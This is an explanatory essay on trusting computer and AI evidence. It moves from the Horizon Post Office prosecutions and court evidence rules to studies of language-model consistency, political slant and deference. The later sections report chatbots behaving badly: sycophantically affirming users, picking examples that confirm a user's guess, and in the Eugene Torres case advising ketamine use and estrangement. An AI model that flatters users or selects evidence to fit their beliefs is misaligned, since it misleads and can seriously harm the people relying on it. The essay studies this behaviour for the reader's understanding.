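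Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, phoned the Post Office's helplines dozens of times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office then sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 the High Court held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had the burden of showing that they were wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and no means of inspecting Horizon. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

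Seema Misra had a lawyer and a computer expert when she stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000 at her Post Office branch in West Byfleet. Her expert could suggest ways in which Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, might have failed, but he did not have the records he needed to show that it had. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a newly found bug that caused accounting errors at dozens of branches. They wrote that it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data, but the defence never heard about it.

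The faults came to light slowly:

- In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Alan Bates, who had lost his own branch, helped found a campaign group.
- In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that the Post Office had hired, reported two defects that had affected 76 branches. A barrister then warned the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of.
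- In December 2019, after 555 claimants had sued the Post Office, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.
- In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, calling the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court".
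- In May 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at a stroke.

The Ministry of Justice says "hundreds" of subpostmasters were wrongly convicted. Dillon, in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*, gives an unofficial figure of more than 900. In the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

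Horizon handled most transactions correctly, which made the presumption seem more reasonable than it was. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 branches, the software wrongly reports a shortfall at 20 branches in one year, and someone steals from 30 others. The software is right about 99.8% of branches. But investigators visit only the 50 branches with reported shortfalls, and the software is at fault at 20 of those, or 40%. A court needs to know how reliable the system is in cases like the one before it, which the overall success rate doesn't measure.

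People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the presumption. Some respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence argued that the real problem was the prosecution withholding information from the defence. The Court of Appeal's criticism was also largely about this. The two problems were connected, because a subpostmaster needed some sign that Horizon had malfunctioned to displace the presumption, and the best signs were in error logs that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. If prosecutors had been obliged to prove that the system worked, they would have had more reason to open those logs. But they might still have satisfied the court by calling a witness like Jenkins, as section 69 had allowed.

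### The British review

In a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyser readouts in the second group, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor's signal. Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated because police now use systems whose outputs are probabilities.

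Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a February 2026 proposal in the House of Lords to make prosecutors show that any relevant hardware and software were reliable. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported requirements of this kind. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti returned with a narrower version, which would have abolished the presumption that computers work correctly but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge.

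The justice minister Baroness Levitt opposed it in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026). She said that prosecutors rely on some kind of computer evidence in an estimated 90% of criminal cases. In a rape case, this evidence might be messages between the defendant and the complainant, and British police can't compel a foreign social media company to certify that its system was working. As a former defence lawyer, she expected defence lawyers to challenge whatever they could. Lord Arbuthnot answered this kind of argument by citing the government's own international comparisons. Germany, for example, requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and its courts still function.

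Levitt proposed new court rules instead of the amendment, with extra safeguards and fuller disclosure where computer evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, so the presumption that computers work correctly survived. Baroness Kidron had asked how a defendant could make a case without access to the system. Levitt answered that once the defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working. That burden is heavy, but the subpostmasters rarely managed to raise such an issue. Fuller disclosure would help only if it came before the defendant had to do so.

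### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

US federal courts require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable. In those courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision replaced *Frye*'s general-acceptance test with a broader inquiry into the method. But a party can sometimes offer a machine's conclusion without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a face recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". Opponents can't cross-examine software, and the person who ran it may know nothing about its errors.

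Another rule, 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate a result by describing the process and showing that it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. For example, a Horizon printout could be authentic but inaccurate.

The committee published its proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. Under the rule, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the Rule 702 standards if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that some commenters saw no problem yet and that the American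 Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports warnings from litigators that judges were accepting AI evidence at face value.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. Under the new draft, the party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side and show that the evidence rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the result, and other proof would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. An opponent could therefore insist on proof of reliability without first finding a bug, a protection that Castleton and Misra lacked.

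The redraft might not have helped them. It covers only artificial intelligence, which it defines as systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Horizon mostly added up transactions, so a court could easily decide that the rule didn't cover it. In the British review, by contrast, Horizon is an example of what reform should cover. The earlier phrase, "machine-generated evidence", was wider, but most commenters thought it too wide.

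In June 2026, the committee that oversees the federal rules sent proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version can take effect for at least three years. Ontario may move sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have a text in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

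## Whether language models resemble instruments

Horizon added up transactions, so an engineer with the right records could trace a false shortfall to a particular fault. A language model composes text from learned probabilities, and no single line of code explains why an answer took one side in a dispute. Its users need other grounds for trusting it. Scientists trusted instruments that showed no visible human influence, gave repeatable readings, agreed with other instruments and had a stated margin of error. Thermometer users also rarely had reason to doubt that the reading was the same whoever looked at it.

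### Human choices inside the model

A chatbot's answer carries nobody's name, but people affect it at several points. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, follows a system from training to reply, and human choices enter at each stage:

- Training text: developers choose the writing that the model learns from.
- Example answers and ratings: before preference training, developers also train the model on selected pairs of instructions and responses.
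- Hidden instructions: developers write these in what they call a system prompt. They may also add filters that block some questions or answers.
- Word selection: a decoding rule picks each next word from the model's probabilities. It can favour the likeliest word or allow more variety.

Later training changes the same internal numbers that hold a language model's knowledge and skills. Lin's list of misconceptions includes the idea that this training is a removable filter over a neutral model. Undoing the training wouldn't uncover a neutral model anyway, because people with opinions wrote the text the model first learned from.

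Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, measured how much the later training can change a model's answers. They used an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, which 5,171 adults had already answered. Before its later training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored within the normal human range for good, safe and alive. The version Meta had trained further, partly on human preferences, scored below that range on all three. Meta may not have intended this change. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't show which training step caused the drop.

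A single sentence of instruction can change a model's answers too. On a longer survey covering human nature, morality and society, the researchers put one sentence before each question. "You are a tax accountant" shifted the models toward a hierarchical view of authority and a human-centred view of nature. A sentence describing an accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed more answers, and changed them by more. Users of a commercial chatbot normally see only the reply, so they can't tell what instructions came before it.

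A thermometer keeps the same mechanism throughout its use, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or screen. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, contrasts classical instruments, whose makers fix in advance how a signal becomes a reading, with instruments that learn this from data. Two trained systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. A commenter on the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* gives an informal example. Given the same questions on an online political quiz, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored further left than any other model, while the company's older GPT-4o was one of the most moderate. The commenter concedes that the questions are arbitrary, so the scores are weak evidence of which version is closer to neutral.

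Some developers accept that they owe users an account of these choices. Laurentia Romaniuk, who works on model behaviour at OpenAI, says in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that a company building such a powerful tool must be willing to share how it steers the model. Physicists faced a similar problem after the Second World War, when Kodak and Ilford perfected a film that revealed the tracks of elementary particles but kept its composition secret. According to Galison's *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, the physicists could then never be fully confident that they understood the processes they were studying. A published system prompt reveals one ingredient of a chatbot, but not the training text or the ratings.

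### Asking the same question again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

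Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent mistakes will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The percentages also don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Someone asking for advice in plain text might see fewer failures. But for everyday questions too, a single score can hide a good deal of inconsistency.

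Results were similar on a harder task. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images to each model three times. The six leading models had mixed results, meaning they were right in only one or two of the three passes, on 11 to 28 questions (5% to 12%). A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had mixed results on 100. The most repeatable model wasn't the most accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol had mixed results on only 11 questions but was wrong every time on 31, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 had mixed results on 28 and was wrong every time on 15.

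Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found some variation between runs at temperature 0 in models that run on a company's servers. In two experiments with made-up words, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 32% and 36% of items. Each item had two options, so random guessing would have produced three matching answers 25% of the time. A model running on the researchers' own computer, with no randomness in its word choice, gave three matching answers on only 49% to 58% of items, so something else in the procedure must have contributed to the variation. Questions about real words may give steadier answers.

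When an instrument's needle wobbles, the person reading it can see that the measurement is unsteady. A chatbot user usually asks once and sees one fluent answer, with no sign of how different the answer would be if they asked again.

### Comparing one model with another

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their longer survey, with 119 possible positions, to eight models from six laboratories, ten times each. The models' answers matched on about half of the positions. All eight models gave answers that described human nature as a product of both biology and environment, for example, and society as unjust. The answers differed most on questions such as whether tradition is a source of knowledge and whether morality has a transcendent source. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, gave answers that endorsed collectivism.

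Even the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers point out that the models share training data and methods, so they aren't independent. Regnault's air thermometers, by contrast, differed in ways that might have affected their readings. The eight models' average was below the human average on all four scales of the shorter questionnaire, and the Llama comparison suggests that the later training may be responsible. If so, the models agree because their training gave them the same error.

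The political differences between models vary by topic. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) ranked models separately for each topic. On gun control, the conservative-leaning models included Phi 4, Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning ones included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. On immigration, the two groups had different members. If a model's political lean changes with the topic, a user can't correct for it by a fixed amount, the way astronomers could correct for a colleague's constant delay.

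Developers also use models to evaluate other models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two models that graded pairs of answers for even-handedness. Claude marked a pair down when both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments or better evidence. The other grader appears to have given such differences less weight. A developer who wants to score even-handedness therefore has to decide first which grader to trust.

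### Stating an error

Worthington told his readers how far off his times could be. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) mentions the usual notice under a chatbot's answers, which warns that the AI "can make mistakes". The notice doesn't give the size of the error or the subjects where mistakes are most likely, so a user can't tell how often to check the answers.

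Benchmarks come closer, since they count the mistakes on a known set of questions. *Humanity's First Exam* also gives a margin of error with its scores. But the results hold for those questions, and Žliobaitė explains why they are hard to extend to others. With a classical instrument, scientists can usually describe the error as noise, a constant bias or limited resolution. The error of a learned instrument also depends on its training data, its design and whether the new task resembles the old ones. For instance, computing specialists often develop programs that read medical images, and doctors use them without knowing all the ways they fail outside the original tests.

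Models can also give a confidence level with each answer, but quarrels and other personal matters seldom have a known right answer to check that level against.

### Who asks, and in what words

The Washington Post reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. The newspaper had told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and had given them three other instructions unrelated to politics. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes an attempt to repeat the test, which got similar results with those instructions and then removed them in stages.

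| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions, as the newspaper reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fringe questions left out | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row changes the set of questions, so only the first three rows show the effect of the instructions, which is still large. A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side. The instruction not to give the essay a title also seemed to matter, perhaps because "essay" suggests arguing for one position. The author is less sure of this because the differences were within the margin of error.

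An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. Under stricter scoring in the final condition, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning arguments. Other AI models scored the answers, and the author checked samples by hand. A thermometer would have failed Regnault's test if it read 80 or 34 depending on the length of its label.

These experiments varied the instructions, but a person's wording can also reveal which side they are on. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes tests that use both neutral and politically charged versions of questions for this reason. A model's tendency to simply agree with the person is called sycophancy. An instrument such as a thermometer has no comparable fault, because its reading doesn't depend on what the patient hopes it will be.

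### The Stanford study of perceived slant

In 2025, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth directly studied whether users notice a slant in models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers. Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had produced them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). A company's reputation therefore could not affect the 180,126 judgments they made.

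On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in seven. Participants rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's. Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, came second. On average, participants' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

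One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it, because this promotes fairness and shows that every life has value. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and participants judged it left-leaning. When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and acknowledged that there was no consensus. Answers given under this instruction more often contained words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Participants found these answers less biased and better, and trusted them more. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

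The agreement between the parties makes it hard to attribute the result to conservatives disliking the answers, but the result is still a measure of perception. Hall warns that people can see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as biased, and most of the questions were about values, which facts can't settle. Comparing answers also made slant easier to spot than it would be for someone at home who asks ChatGPT about the death penalty and sees only one answer.

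Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* by showing people one answer at a time. Their 7,434 American participants each rated answers on four issues. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side, but Grok's didn't. The Grok result differs from the Stanford result for xAI, possibly because the models were newer or because approval isn't the same as perceived slant.

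The researchers also proposed a definition of a neutral answer. They first discard any answer if another has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Suppose three answers have approval scores from the two sides of 0.8 and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 0.5. The third is discarded because the second scores higher with both sides, and the second then wins because its scores are equal. In the study, answers with one short paragraph for each side won most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people liked them nearly as much as answers that took their own side.

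This definition gives developers something to test, but unlike temperature, it depends on the audience. If one side changed its mind about what counts as a fair argument, the neutral answer would change too. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable, and Stray and colleagues offer something closer to broad acceptability.

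They also asked people whether each answer was biased, fair and inclusive of their own view. These ratings correlated so closely with approval that the questions seemed to measure a single attitude. This matters for research on perceived objectivity, because people who call an answer unbiased may mean little more than that they liked it.

Perceived slant can affect how persuasive a model is, as well as how people rate it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which some Republicans read that models like ChatGPT might lean left because of their training data, while some Democrats read that these models might lean right. Because the warnings gave opposite accounts of the same technology, the experiment tested the effect of people's beliefs about slant, regardless of which account was more accurate.

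### Features that make an answer look impersonal

A language model's answer can be slanted and still look as though nobody in particular wrote it. Four features plausibly contribute to this impression. The tone stays even whether the subject is tax or divorce, no author is visible, and the layout is much the same for every subject, often with headings and short lists. Many sentences also don't mention who is acting or judging. For example, "It is considered rude to cancel so late" leaves out who considers it rude, whereas a friend would say "I think that was rude".

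Newspapers offer a precedent. In a chapter of the collection edited by Padovani and colleagues, Galison describes how American reporters began to standardise their stories during the Civil War, opening with who, what, when and where and then adding detail paragraph by paragraph. By the 1890s, papers were printing news and opinion in separate sections and in different styles. The standard form reinforced the impression that a paper belonged to no party, although editors still chose which stories to print.

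Chatbots get their style from their developers. Lin attributes the familiar "assistant voice" to default settings, such as low temperature and long, cautious system prompts, rather than to anything intrinsic to the model. What a chatbot says can also make it seem like an instrument. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked directly about its politics, replies that it is a language model and holds no views, although earlier studies had found that its answers tended to lean left.

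The Stanford experiment and the one by Stray and colleagues both found that people see balanced answers as fairer. But the balanced answers differed in their arguments as well as their wording, so neither study shows the effect of an even tone alone. To measure that, an experimenter would have to keep the arguments fixed and change only the tone. Lin cites user studies in which human-like features of an interface changed how people judged accuracy and risk. These studies bear only indirectly on the effect of a missing author, since they tested adding human-like features to an interface, not removing a name from a text.

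There is less evidence for the claims about layout and agentless sentences. Neither of the two political studies varied these features separately, and the newspaper parallel shows only that editors adopted such a style. The replication of the Washington Post's test did include an instruction not to write in the first person, and found that it had little effect on how one-sided the answers were. That result does not show whether the instruction changed how impartial the model seemed to readers.

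### Whether people should defer to a reliable machine

Galison uses "algorist" for someone who distrusts human judgment so much that they regard any use of it as a breach of objectivity. His main example is a 1996 review by the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl, who compared experts' predictions with those of formulas and statistical tables in fields from sentencing to psychiatry. In 128 of 136 studies, the mechanical method did at least as well as the experts. Grove and Meehl concluded that withholding the mechanical method was immoral. Many American states have since written sentencing or parole algorithms into law.

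Galison sees this as a repeat of the nineteenth-century hope of reaching objectivity by giving up judgment. He counters with cases from the 1930s and 1940s, when trained observers sorted the spectra of stars and read brain-wave recordings better than any fixed procedure could. He also objects that a defendant can't properly challenge a secret formula. In a related criticism, Tarleton Gillespie uses "algorithmic objectivity" to describe how companies present a technical process as a guarantee of impartiality. Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford similarly argue that talk of AI as both mysterious and highly accurate shields its makers from responsibility.

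A better program can overturn Galison's objection that humans are more skilled, because that is a fact about a particular time and task. His objection to secrecy holds however accurate the program becomes, because a person with an unusual case needs to know whether the program took it into account.

Philosophers on the other side of the dispute put reliability first. Linda Zagzebski holds that a person should let a recognised authority's judgment replace their own reasons, a view known as preemption. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out how preemption would apply to machines. The argument rests on track records. Suppose a program gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right and a doctor gets 75. If the doctor always adopts the program's answer, she gets 90. If she overrides it ten times, correcting three mistakes and changing seven right answers to wrong ones, she gets 86. Overriding improves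 her accuracy only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. The argument does not require the program to be neutral or free of human choices.

Programs now surpass experts at some tasks. Lange notes that AI systems can, in some cases, read X-rays and other scans more accurately than doctors. Kelly and colleagues document simple failures, but they also cite a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, and AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A computer has formally verified the mathematical work, so mathematicians can accept it without having to trust the model or judge whether it is impartial. A patient who receives a diagnosis from an AI system cannot check it this way and must rely on the system's track record.

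Lange thinks preemption goes too far with AI. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know, and they may lose the ability to notice when it has gone wrong. If the system gives no usable reasons, they have abandoned their own reasons and are left with none. He also claims that such systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, but chatbots often hedge.

His alternative is to treat the machine's output as one strong reason among others. He argues that a user should defer unless the question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. When none of these exceptions applies, this comes close to preemption in practice, so much depends on whether users can recognise them.

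Scholars also disagree about whether a machine can be an authority. Rico Hauswald argues that it can, if authority consists in being better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that something that can't take responsibility or answer for its mistakes can't be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) likewise denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert in the human sense, and that something can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert".

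Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Mizrahi's point about responsibility matters for who is accountable when advice turns out badly, but it doesn't show that the advice is less likely to be right. Bartsch, Neuberger and colleagues, in *Epistemic authority in the digital public sphere*, distinguish two conditions that are more useful here. People must recognise a source as knowing more than they do, and the source must actually know more. An impersonal style can help a source meet the first condition without affecting the second.

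The case for deference is therefore strongest where a model has a measured record on the same kind of question. Connor Frame's quarrel with his friends fails Lange's conditions in two ways. Nobody had measured how often ChatGPT judges quarrels correctly, and because Frame had been there, he knew things he hadn't told ChatGPT.

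## What Bayesian models say about trusting an agreeable source

Suppose someone in Connor Frame's position asks a chatbot whether he was right, and it says yes. How much more confident he should be depends largely on how often the chatbot also says yes to people who were wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the exact increase.

### What one yes is worth

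The rule is simplest to state in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9.

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. When the evidence is a yes from some source:

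Likelihood ratio = share of true claims that get a yes / share of false claims that get a yes

Suppose a user is 50% sure of a claim and believes that the model answers yes to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 9, so one yes moves the user from even odds to 9 to 1, or 90% confidence. If the model in fact answers yes to 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones, the ratio is only about 1.12, and the user should be about 53% sure. The user is overconfident because they underestimated how often the model answers yes to false claims.

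A no from the same model should change the user's belief more than a yes does. The model answers no to 5% of true claims and 15% of false ones, so a no divides the odds that a claim is true by three. A user who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should lower that to 25%.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured how often Llama-3-8B, an older and fairly small model from Meta, agreed with a statement and, separately, with its opposite. On settled facts such as the shape of the Earth, the model agreed with true statements about 96% of the time and with false ones less than 6% of the time, a ratio of at least 16. On seven other topics, it agreed with both sides 93% of the time on average. Most of these were matters of taste, such as cats or dogs, but one was a common misconception about sugar. So a user who has found a model reliable on plain facts can't assume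 that its agreement is as informative on other subjects.

How strongly a model's affirmation indicates that a user is in the right depends on the ratio between how often the model affirms users who are in the right and how often it affirms users who are in the wrong. Most published rates of agreement don't include both numbers. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this figure doesn't separate the two groups of users.

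### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the user asks three times and gets a yes each time. If they treat the answers as independent, they multiply the odds by 9 three times, reach 729 to 1, and end up 99.9% sure. With the true ratio, three independent yeses would justify only about 58%. Even 58% is too high if the answers share errors, which is likely when they all come from one model responding to one person's account. If whatever produced the first yes was certain to produce the other two, they add no evidence and the user should stay at 53%.

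Users make a mistake when they treat an agreeable source as independent evidence. Economists call one part of this mistake correlation neglect, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration.

Correlation neglect can mislead someone even when the chatbot doesn't flatter. For example, a man's memories of a quarrel might triple the odds that he was in the right, raising his confidence from 50% to 75%. He tells a chatbot everything he remembers, and it correctly concludes that he was probably right. If he treats this conclusion as new evidence of the same strength, he triples the odds again and reaches 90%, even though the chatbot based its conclusion only on what he told it.

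Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a general model of this problem in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. A person and an AI each hold some pieces of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. The person should give the AI less weight as the overlap grows, and none if the overlap is complete. When the overlap is high, a more capable AI can make a person who ignores the overlap less accurate, because there is more evidence to count twice. When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the overlap isn't complete because the chatbot has some general knowledge of how people behave, but all its facts about the quarrel come from the user.

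The user's opinion can get into the answer too. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that four recent models had answered correctly and asked them again, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer, and did so about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the reply. This suggests that they were partly treating the claim as evidence, and not just deferring to the user. Either way, some of the apparent confirmation is the user's own opinion repeated.

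### Examples chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can also mislead by choosing which evidence to show. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled a user who is trying to find a rule, tells a chatbot their current guess, and receives an example. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and draws examples from the process that produces them, so the user's beliefs move toward the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws examples that would be typical if the guess were correct.

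Suppose a user has seen the numbers 2-4-6 and is deciding between two rules, "even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". The chatbot then shows them 8-10-12. If the rule were only "even numbers", a random example would seldom go up by exactly two, so the user takes 8-10-12 as strong evidence for the narrower rule. But if the chatbot picked the example because the user had mentioned that rule, it would have picked it under either rule. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the example should not have changed the user's beliefs about the rule.

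Batista and Griffiths prove that the average probability many such users give to each rule does not change during the conversation. If 20% of users would have named the right rule at the start, about 20% would name it at the end. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit a guess and becomes surer of it.

An experiment tested the prediction on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences, with different instructions for each of five groups.

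| What the AI had to do | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Show even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Show even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Run the task in its usual manner | 5.9% |

Participants who saw the AI's usual behaviour found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, yet their confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Confidence rose by 9.5 points when the AI deliberately fitted its examples to participants' guesses. It fell by 56.8 points among those who saw random sequences, which was sensible because most of them had discovered that their first guess was wrong but hadn't found the right one.

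The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The fivefold difference came from an exploratory comparison. In a planned comparison, contradicting people's guesses didn't lead significantly more of them to the rule than confirming their guesses did. One possible reason is that a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps", whereas random numbers rule out many wrong guesses at once. The random group also had the most dropouts, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed.

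Praise on its own may matter less than the choice of examples. The group that received praise did no worse than the group with the AI's usual behaviour. Similarly, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found no association between flattery and opinion change in a 616-person experiment with spoken conversations about feminism.

### Delusional spiraling

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether something like this could happen to a person who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are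 safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with the probability she currently gives to each.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and the chatbot may invent it.
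4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that every reply is impartial.

Each reply shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one answer or the other. If she happens to say "dangerous" first and gets a sycophantic reply, she moves to 60% for "dangerous", which makes her more likely to say it again in the next round. Once replies supporting "dangerous" outnumber the others by twelve, she is over 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy.

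Such spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because its replies contained no information about vaccines and left her as likely to end up on one side as the other. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinion.

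Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them. When the chatbot has two true facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports the false belief. A chatbot that always looks for such a fact can therefore push a mistaken user further from the truth in most rounds without saying anything false.

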